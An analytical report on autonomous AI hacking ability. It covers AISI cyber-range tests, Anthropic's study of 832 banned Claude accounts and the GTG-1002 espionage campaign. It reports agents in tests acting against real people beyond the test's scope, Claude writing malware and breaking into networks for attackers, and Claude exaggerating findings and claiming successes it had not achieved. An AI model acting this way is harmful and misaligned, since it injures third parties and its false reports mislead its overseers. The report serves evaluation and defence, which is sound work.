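The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI agents on long series of linked steps as well as on isolated challenges. It runs the longer tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attack or defense. An agent in a range has to use what it learned at one step to start the next, often for many hours. Nobody directs or approves its steps once a run has begun, so the results, unlike cost figures and expert estimates, show what a model can do on its own.

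These results improved quickly during 2026. In April, AISI reported that the best model had taken over a weakly defended network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. On December 1, it reported that two newer models had broken into a much better protected network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger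 security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way to break in.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The agents began with a computer connected to the network but no account on it, and they had to gain administrator control of the research section. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave them only that objective.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
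|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

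The agents formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. This work resembles weaponization, the stage that Google's experts estimated to be the most expensive on average. Human attackers have mostly done that work before an intrusion, but these agents did some of it during the intrusion.

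A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside, though it is better evidence about the later stages. The mistake can't fully explain the success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in the same range.

Other conditions favored the agents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public might not get the same results. It had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services. But Zorz notes that better scaffolding (the software that gives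 a model its tools and memory), a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. AISI tested what the models could do on their own and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker (uplift).

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that AI progress changes the risks for all organizations. Many organizations have worse security than Zero Energy, and older models had already succeeded against networks with such security. Zero Energy alone wouldn't support such a broad conclusion, because few organizations have a network like it.

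### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with network access but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal account details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the simulated attack as beginning with reconnaissance, but this means exploring a network the agent can already reach and doesn't include finding a victim.

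AISI divided the intrusion into 32 steps, each leading to the next, and counts how many the agent completes. An agent that gets halfway in every run averages 16 steps, even though it never reaches the database. During a run, the agent learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery. The agent has to get through ordinary office computers before it reaches the control system.

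| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an account of AISI's findings by the AI news site The Decoder. In May, AISI gave the number of finished runs as three instead of two, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

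The last row of the table comes from the same post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic had given AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, under the same name. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three of ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Its new success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

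In the earlier failed attempts at Cooling Tower, both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part and never really faced the industrial part. Those failures are therefore not evidence of a weakness with industrial equipment.

AISI also tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2 got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking.

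### The arithmetic of a long chain

The simplest model of a long intrusion treats all the steps as equally hard and independent. If an agent completes each step with probability p, it completes all 32 with probability p³². It would have to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at about 98.4% to finish 60%. A modest improvement in skill can therefore look like a sudden jump on a range, since cutting failures per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the agent's completion rate.

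The same assumption predicts how far an average run gets. The chance of completing at least the first k steps is pᵏ, so the expected number of completed steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

For p = 96.3%, this comes to about 18 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs but averaged 22 steps. Its three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 17.7. If the assumption held, failed runs would end after only about 12 steps on average.

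With only ten runs, a gap of four steps could be chance, but the other two models depart from the prediction in the same direction. GPT-5.5 finished 20% of its runs, which implies an average of 15 or 16 steps, but it averaged about 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies about two finished runs out of ten, but it finished none.

The likely explanation is that some steps are harder than others. Agents seem to complete the early steps fairly reliably, and many runs then stop at a few difficult steps later in the chain. An agent that failed only at the 19th step, where it succeeded 30% of the time, would finish 30% of its runs, stop after 18 steps in the rest, and average 22.2 steps. A single hard step can therefore explain the result about as well as 32 moderately risky ones, and better than 32 equally risky ones. Other patterns would produce the same average, so this example doesn't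 show which steps are difficult.

GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. AISI points out that such results don't show why an agent stalled, because it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep following a long plan. The cause matters for forecasting because better planning would help an agent through many different networks, while a missing skill might matter only in networks that require it.

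A fixed chance of success per step is also artificial, since an agent that fails can usually try something else. A run often ends only when the agent finishes or uses up its budget, so the size of the budget affects the score.

### The effect of the computing budget

Evaluators measure the budget in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in The Last Ones, counting the model's reasoning, its output and everything it reads, including the results of its own commands. When the record of a run gets too long for the model to handle at once, the scaffolding replaces the older parts with a summary.

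Large token budgets used to make little difference because agents lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests run with the security company Irregular, reports that this began to change with the models of November 2025. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. About 8% of AISI's tasks in this experiment, which were separate challenges rather than ranges, were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

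The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about five points, and the next five points would require another 50 million tokens. A low score on a small budget is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, though an attacker needs more and more tokens for each further gain.

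*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined the same question for five models in The Last Ones. Three were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off early in the chain, apparently because the later steps were beyond it. The later version of Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but just short of the maximum score.

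In May, AISI had expected a budget above 100 million tokens to help recent models in particular. But Mythos Preview's performance leveled off, which suggests that more tokens alone wouldn't have been enough to complete many of its unfinished runs. Different scaffolding might have helped, since McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple set-up and describe their results as a conservative estimate.

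Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small token budget, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed.

This figure can be compared with the cost of human labor. Suppose a run costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time, so a success costs about $333. At the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed, 20 hours of expert work costs about $5,000, far more than the agent. At the $30,000 that SaferAI's risk models assume for a Russian professional, the same work costs about $300, so the agent saves no money. If the agent succeeded 60% of the time, it would be cheaper than either. The $100 is a round number close to the $85 that AISI gives for 100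 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither model got as far.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI had too few ranges to calculate a rate of progress from them, so it uses a larger set of separate hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time, usually 80% in AISI's work. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

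In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with almost 6 times at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

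The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures similar time horizons for software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

The underlying times are less certain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have measured times. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so AISI could no longer use the tests to find the upper limit of its ability. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The token limit keeps models comparable over the years, but it is a fortieth of what AISI allows in The Last Ones. It also holds back newer models the most, so actual growth could be faster than reported.

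Zero Energy is a single network of a different kind, so its results can't be used to estimate a new doubling time. But they suggest that progress continued after the jump in April. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra then needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time.

The best models' abilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can run. In July, AISI estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was 4 months on separate tasks and almost 7 in the ranges. AISI gives the range figure less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks, but that figure may be more relevant to whole intrusions. Open-weight models may or may not match the latest gains as quickly. After release, nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them,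 and users can often undo their training to refuse harmful requests.

### Stages outside the ranges

Compared with a full crime script, the ranges cover a fairly narrow middle part.

| Part of the crime | Who performs it in AISI's ranges |
|---|---|
| Choosing a victim and a purpose | AISI |
| Paying for computing, servers and access to a model | AISI |
| Getting into the network | Already done in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, partly bypassed by mistake in Zero Energy |
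| Exploring the network and gaining control | The agent |
| Reaching the final objective | The agent, where the range includes one |
| Demanding and laundering a payment | Nobody |
| Avoiding arrest | Nobody |

An agent that finishes a run has shown it can carry out the fourth part unattended and, depending on the range, some of the fifth. The Zero Energy test ended with administrator control. A spy would still have had to work out which research was worth stealing and remove it unnoticed, and an extortionist would have had to make the company pay. Servers and model access were also easy to get in the tests, whereas a real offender has to obtain them without being identified or cut off.

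Even in the part that the ranges cover, the agents had an easier time than real intruders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not lower an agent's score. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. AISI also announced plans for ranges with monitoring and real-time responses.

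Zero Energy fulfills part of that plan. Its protective software could interfere with the agents, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and trying to remove them. The median run lasted over 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team many opportunities to notice something. An agent that had to avoid attention might work more slowly or fail more often, but these results don't show by how much. Many real organizations have nobody watching at night, so the simulation's lack of defenders is less unrealistic for them than for a bank.

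Of the things the simulations leave out, the choice of target bears most directly on human decisions. AISI chooses the network and the objective, and the agent is supposed to stay within them. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people beyond the scope of a hacking test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026), it said it could resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of runs.

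## What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

In AISI's tests, researchers chose the network and the objective, and the agent did everything else. Real attackers decide which tasks to give an AI, and their victims can rarely tell which ones they chose. AI developers can tell when the attackers are their own customers, because they have records of what those customers typed.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users had Claude help them prepare attacks, especially by writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving from machine to machine inside a network). Lateral movement was a central part of the task in AISI's ranges.

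### How the activity became data

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and through investigations by its threat intelligence staff. It banned other accounts during the year too, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE's catalogue. They summarized what each user had done, identified the tactics and techniques in the summary, and matched them to entries in version 18 of the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

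That comes to 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. An observation is therefore probably one technique counted once per account, however often the user relied on it. If so, someone who asked for a single password-stealing script would add as much to the total as someone who stole passwords from a hundred machines.

The observations also combine very different degrees of AI involvement. The telecommunications company Verizon analyzed an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts, in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). According to the report, the data include both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had it carry out the technique as an agent. A user who has Claude write a program for copying files and a user who has it copy a victim's files unattended can both count as "collecting data". The figures therefore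 indicate which stages Claude contributed to, but not whether it helped a person carry them out or did so itself.

### Mostly preparation

The categories in the table overlap, since most users wanted help with many things.

| What the user wanted Claude's help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools and other capabilities | 69% |
| Writing malware (included in the row above) | 67.3% |
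| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Data collection ranks near the top even though it happens late in an attack, probably because much malware is designed to steal data, and a request to write it counts as data collection even if nobody ever runs the program. The same applies to disguising code and getting past security software. Both were part of what MITRE then called defense evasion, the most common tactic in the data, appearing in 84.4% of accounts. A malware author can do much of this work long before choosing a victim.

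The later stages look even rarer as a share of all observations. Removing data and causing damage account for 2.8% each, gaining higher permissions for 2.4%, and lateral movement for 0.7%. These percentages partly depend on how many techniques MITRE lists under each tactic. Defense evasion has 64 across the catalogue's sections for company networks and mobile devices, and lateral movement has far fewer, so an account has more ways to be counted under defense evasion. The share of accounts is a better measure of how many users wanted help with a stage.

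The emphasis on malware may come partly from the fact that about 80% of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and people mostly use programming tools to write programs. But the emphasis also fits Google DeepMind's survey of famous attacks, in which attackers devoted the largest share of their resources to weaponization.

Few users wanted help inside a network, and this is harder to interpret. Many may never have got into one. Others may have found ordinary hacking tools good enough, or Claude may have refused. Attacks on cloud services and on the systems that manage a company's user accounts were also less common in the data than real intrusions would suggest. For most of the year, the available models were weaker than those in AISI's recent tests.

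Most of the techniques were old. For each technique the users had asked about, Verizon counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. The count would miss a completely new technique, because the catalogue would have no entry for it. But it suggests that Claude mainly helped these users do more quickly what other attackers already did and defenders already knew how to look for.

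### Changes during the year

The ranking of the most common techniques hardly changed between the first six months and the second, and neither did the median of 16 techniques per account. Guru and colleagues describe what did change as a "subtle directional shift" toward work inside a victim's network:

| Technique | Change from first half to second |
|---|---|
| Finding user accounts on a compromised system | +8.9% |
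| Automated removal of data | +6.2% |
| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Developing capabilities | −12% |

These changes are small. If the last figure refers to the share of accounts, and each half had the same number of accounts, a relative fall of 12% would mean that about 73% of accounts used Claude to develop capabilities in the first half and 65% in the second. Preparation would still be the main use by a wide margin.

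Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, is less cautious. It describes a shift from gaining access toward activity inside the system and concludes that attackers increasingly apply AI "deeper in the attack life cycle". The direction is right, but the summary makes it easy to miss how similar the two halves were.

### The risk score

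Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence links them to, and how they try to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
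| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The components combine automated and human judgments. For instance, Claude grades the user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, while automated classifiers and human investigators both contribute to the impact component. The vulnerability component gives the most points to programming agents and direct programmatic access because they make attacks easier to automate.

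Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if any one of them is missing. SaferAI's ransomware model multiplies the probabilities of the steps for the same reason. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and for that purpose a zero can be misleading. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user playing with a programming agent accidentally produces a working attack tool. The product is zero because the user has no malicious intent, although the model has just provided something dangerous. In the other, a user with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, but nobody has found a victim yet. The product is again zero, even though this is when the developer would most like to step in.

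Adding the components keeps such cases visible, but it also lets a high value in one make up for a low value in another. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, the same as an account with 20 points for each. Dividing each component by its maximum and multiplying the results would give the first account 0 and the second about 0.22 out of 1. The first may belong to a capable criminal who has attacked nobody, and the second to a mediocre one who has already done some damage. For this reason, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues present it as a measure of how concerning a case of misuse is.

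The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Whether such a rise gives useful warning of greater AI autonomy is a separate question.

Nearly all of the increase was from low to medium. In the version of the data that Verizon used, which lacked only the final month, fewer than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical. The average score over the full year was 46.8, and somewhat more than half of the accounts were probably rated low. The boundary between low and medium must therefore be near the middle of the distribution, so a modest rise in scores would put many more accounts in the medium category.

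### Skill, number of techniques and risk

Threat analysts have long judged attackers by their technical skill and by how many techniques they use, but both measures correlate only weakly with the risk score. Skill is part of that score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing skill with the rest of the score, and found a correlation of 0.28. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation, assuming a straight-line relationship.

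Removing skill from the score also made little difference to the ranking. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean no change. Users who had only the chat interface scored about the same for risk as those who had only a programming agent, with no measurable difference between them. This is surprising, because the score gives extra points for the programming agent. Either those points are few, or the chat users made up for them in other parts of the score.

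Users' skill was only loosely related to how many techniques they used. Anthropic reports that the least skilled users used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. It attributes the small gap to AI, which can now do the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

That is plausible, but there are other reasons to expect weak correlations. All 832 users had done something bad enough to get banned, and correlations tend to shrink when a sample leaves out most of the range. Height, for example, predicts basketball ability less well among university players than among all students. Skill is also hard to judge from prompts when an AI has written much of the code. And a single piece of malware that disguises itself, disables security software and copies files counts as several techniques, so using 16 techniques may take less work than it seems.

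The kind of technique was the clearest marker of a high score. The 54 users who had help with lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, nearly 10 above the overall mean. Some techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group, including logging in to other machines remotely, stealing stored passwords and packing up collected data. But high- and low-risk users were about equally likely to want help with phishing or disguising their code.

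The scoring method may account for some of this pattern, since Guru and colleagues say it gives lateral movement and password theft the highest risk weight. They checked for circularity when they looked at skill but report no similar check for these techniques. It would still be reasonable to worry more about someone who uses an AI inside a network than about someone who only asks it for code, but the 10-point difference isn't independent evidence for that view.

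### How stages were linked

The account with the highest score, 100 out of 100, belonged to the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. Its 30 techniques across 13 tactics were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30, so ranking accounts by number of techniques would not have singled it out.

The espionage operation stood out for how its stages were linked, according to Guru and colleagues. Most attackers who use AI have to connect the stages themselves. They ask for a program, run it, interpret the output and make the next request. The espionage group had built scaffolding that let Claude do much of this work. Claude could explore a network, choose what to examine next based on what it found, and use stolen passwords to go further, although people still made some of the important decisions.

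A list of techniques can't show whether an attack could run unattended. An attack with seven stages, for example, has six points at which a person or an agent has to turn the result of one stage into a task for the next. The list of techniques and the number of stages that involved AI would be the same whether a person did this at all six points, an agent did, or they shared the work. But the attack could run unattended only if the agent did it at all six.

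Anyone mapping AI's part in an attack therefore needs to record the links between stages as well as the stages themselves, including who read each result, who chose the next step, and whether the attack could have continued without a person's consent. MITRE's catalogue had no entries for this when Guru and colleagues did their work, and they want it to add categories that span the existing tactics, for behavior such as choosing targets autonomously or changing course mid-attack. MITRE now lists the espionage campaign under its own name and describes what the human operators did and what they automated in ordinary prose, which may be the better format for now.

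The evidence that linking makes an attacker dangerous is weaker. Anthropic extends the point to higher-risk attackers in general, but its detailed comparison covers only one group. That group scored 100 points, which requires the maximum for threat, vulnerability and impact, so its score also reflects clear intent, considerable skill and real victims, including government bodies. With only one case, we can't separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of a capable and determined team. The case is enough to support the narrower finding that counting techniques failed to identify the most autonomous attacker in the data.

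### Missing attackers and missing attacks

The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers who use AI, because all of them used Claude. The sample leaves out people who ran an open-weight model on their own computers or paid for a competitor's, and they may want different things. An attacker who expects Claude to refuse a request, or Anthropic to notice it, has a good reason to use another model for that stage. If attackers do this mostly for work inside a victim's network, the 6.5% figure for lateral movement is too low for AI-assisted attackers in general.

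Anthropic also had to detect the accounts, so the most careful users are presumably underrepresented, and one person may have held several accounts. The requirement for enough detail probably favored accounts with long and varied activity, which would raise the typical number of techniques. Because Guru and colleagues selected the accounts this way, the data can't support their statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Showing that would require counting all such attackers over time.

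Comparisons with later years will be difficult too. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and it now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive. A future sample could include more of the riskiest accounts simply because the company is looking harder for them, or fewer because it blocks their requests. The study period also ended before the large improvement that AISI measured in spring 2026.

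A request for help also doesn't show that an attack took place. Some of these users had real victims, but others may have built malware and never used it, or used it and failed. Verizon's own records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches offer a rough outside check. Of the techniques users sought help with for getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. In Verizon's records, phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before, although one might expect that share to grow if AI had made phishing much more effective. The share that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%.

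Neither figure supports a firm conclusion about AI's effect. The share of breaches that start with phishing would stay constant if every method became more successful at the same rate, or if AI only saved phishers time. Verizon's figures leave out fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might help most. AI may have contributed to the rise in exploited flaws, but organizations also had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before and took longer to fix them. Most of the breaches can't be traced to a particular AI account, so the two sets of records can't show which requests led to an intrusion.

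## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

Anthropic could link requests from one group behind the 832 banned accounts to real intrusions. It calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI. The group had the highest risk score in the data, and Anthropic has published a phase-by-phase account of what Claude did and what people decided.

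Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. That December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

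Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the infrastructure the group used to hide its access to Claude, and targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators also kept to the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks, and observed national holidays. Beijing denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. Office hours are easy to fake, so the attribution rests mostly on the infrastructure and the targets. Anthropic has published little detail about either.

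### The six phases

Before the first attack, people built the scaffolding, which Anthropic calls a framework. It divided an attack into tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the scaffolding the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and press a button to start an attack.

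| Phase | What Claude did | What people chose or approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up and choosing targets | Very little | Built the framework and named the targets |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the results and chose the next step |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote and tested ways to exploit them, and broke in once it had approval | Approved the move to actual exploitation |
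| 4. Collecting passwords and moving through the network | Extracted login details, tested where they worked and mapped what they opened | Reviewed the login details and authorized their use |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| 6. Documentation and handoff | Kept detailed records of the operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

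The agent worked between human approvals, which were sometimes hours apart. If the person had walked away from the keyboard, it would have continued until it needed the next approval.

People chose the victims, but Claude made many smaller decisions about what to target. Inside one network, it found the internal services and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. A spy agency presumably cares far more about which company it attacks than which server its agent looks at first, so the operators gave up little by letting Claude choose the servers.

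Anthropic's report is less clear about how much people controlled the fourth phase. In one passage, Anthropic writes that operators authorized the use of stolen login details to move through a network. In another, it writes that they only reviewed those details and authorized access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second version is right, Claude could enter most machines without human approval.

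The group may also have had a copy of the data before the operator gave the last approval. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logs in, creates an account to keep access, downloads the complete results, sorts them and writes a summary before the operator approves the "final exfiltration targets". If the group already had the data by then, the approval mostly determined what it kept.

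The records Claude kept in the sixth phase let one operator take over from another and let the group resume an attack after an interruption. They also gave the people in charge a basis for their next decisions. Anthropic has evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but it can't see what those teams did, so its account includes almost nothing about the later stages of the operation.

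### Minutes of human attention

Anthropic's shorter post of the same title estimates that humans were involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report gives no total, but the estimate fits the approvals named there. In Anthropic's diagram of the attack, CyberScoop counted at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

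Anthropic reported how long Claude and the human operator each spent on two sequences in the attack. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, preparing to exploit it, breaking in and looking around. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on the database theft, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review and final approval.

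If the other decisions took about as long, four to six of them would take a human between 8 minutes and 2 hours per target. Anthropic seems to treat the work against each target as a separate campaign, so 30 targets would mean at most 120 to 180 critical decisions. The real number was probably much lower, because most of the intrusions failed and many would never have reached the later approvals.

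These times help explain how a small staff could attack so many organizations. Graham told Congress that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator.

### What the 80 to 90% figure counts

Anthropic describes the 80 to 90% figure in several ways. In the full report, it is the share of "tactical operations" that the AI carried out independently, while in the shorter post it is the share of the whole campaign. Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks, and also of the work that had previously required humans. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula.

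The choice of unit makes a big difference:

| What one counts | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Working time in the two published examples | About 95–97% |
| Labor, if Claude replaced ten people and one person managed it | 91% |
| Tasks in the campaign, according to Graham | 80–90% |
| Critical decision points | 0% |

The first row pairs the shortest human time with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest. Other pairings could lower Claude's share to about 86%. The last row is zero by definition, since Anthropic was counting the points where people had to intervene.

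None of these figures includes building the framework or the other teams' work after the handoff. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so it would miss anything the group did by hand or with another model. Counting all this would lower the AI's share of the operation, though nobody outside the group knows by how much.

Anthropic argues that the speed of the attack proves Claude was working autonomously. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter post originally said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day. Nobody can read and approve several requests a second, so the speed is good evidence that people weren't directing each step, though it is weak evidence for any particular percentage of the work being Claude's. Ordinary scanning software also works faster than people can follow. The peak may also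 not be representative of the rest of the campaign, since 5,000 requests at three per second take less than half an hour.

Even if the 80 to 90% figure is right, people could still have held most of the control, because all the later steps depended on each approval. If the operator had refused permission to exploit a flaw, the theft would not have happened, despite Claude's hours of reconnaissance. A failure by Claude mattered less, since the operator could have it try again or move on to another target. People also set the campaign's purpose.

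But a person who approves a step controls it only as far as they understand it. The operator in the first example had at most ten minutes to judge up to four hours of work, and relied on Claude's write-up of the findings. Claude also chose which flaws and data to bring to the operator's attention, so the operator could reject Claude's proposals but couldn't choose options they never heard about.

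The best measure of the human operators' control would be how often they refused requests for approval, since an operator who approved every request would have contributed little beyond choosing the target. Anthropic's diagram suggests that operators sometimes sent Claude back for more work, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they did this or how often they refused. It also hasn't said whether the group's framework could have continued without the approvals if the operators had wanted it to.

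### False findings

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. So operators had to check its results before acting on them, which slowed the campaign. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

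Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. An agent can discover that a password is wrong by trying it, although a failed login may alert the defenders. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable is harder because it requires knowing what is already public and what the intelligence service wants. The fifth phase, in which Anthropic says Claude had the most autonomy, depended heavily on such judgments about documents.

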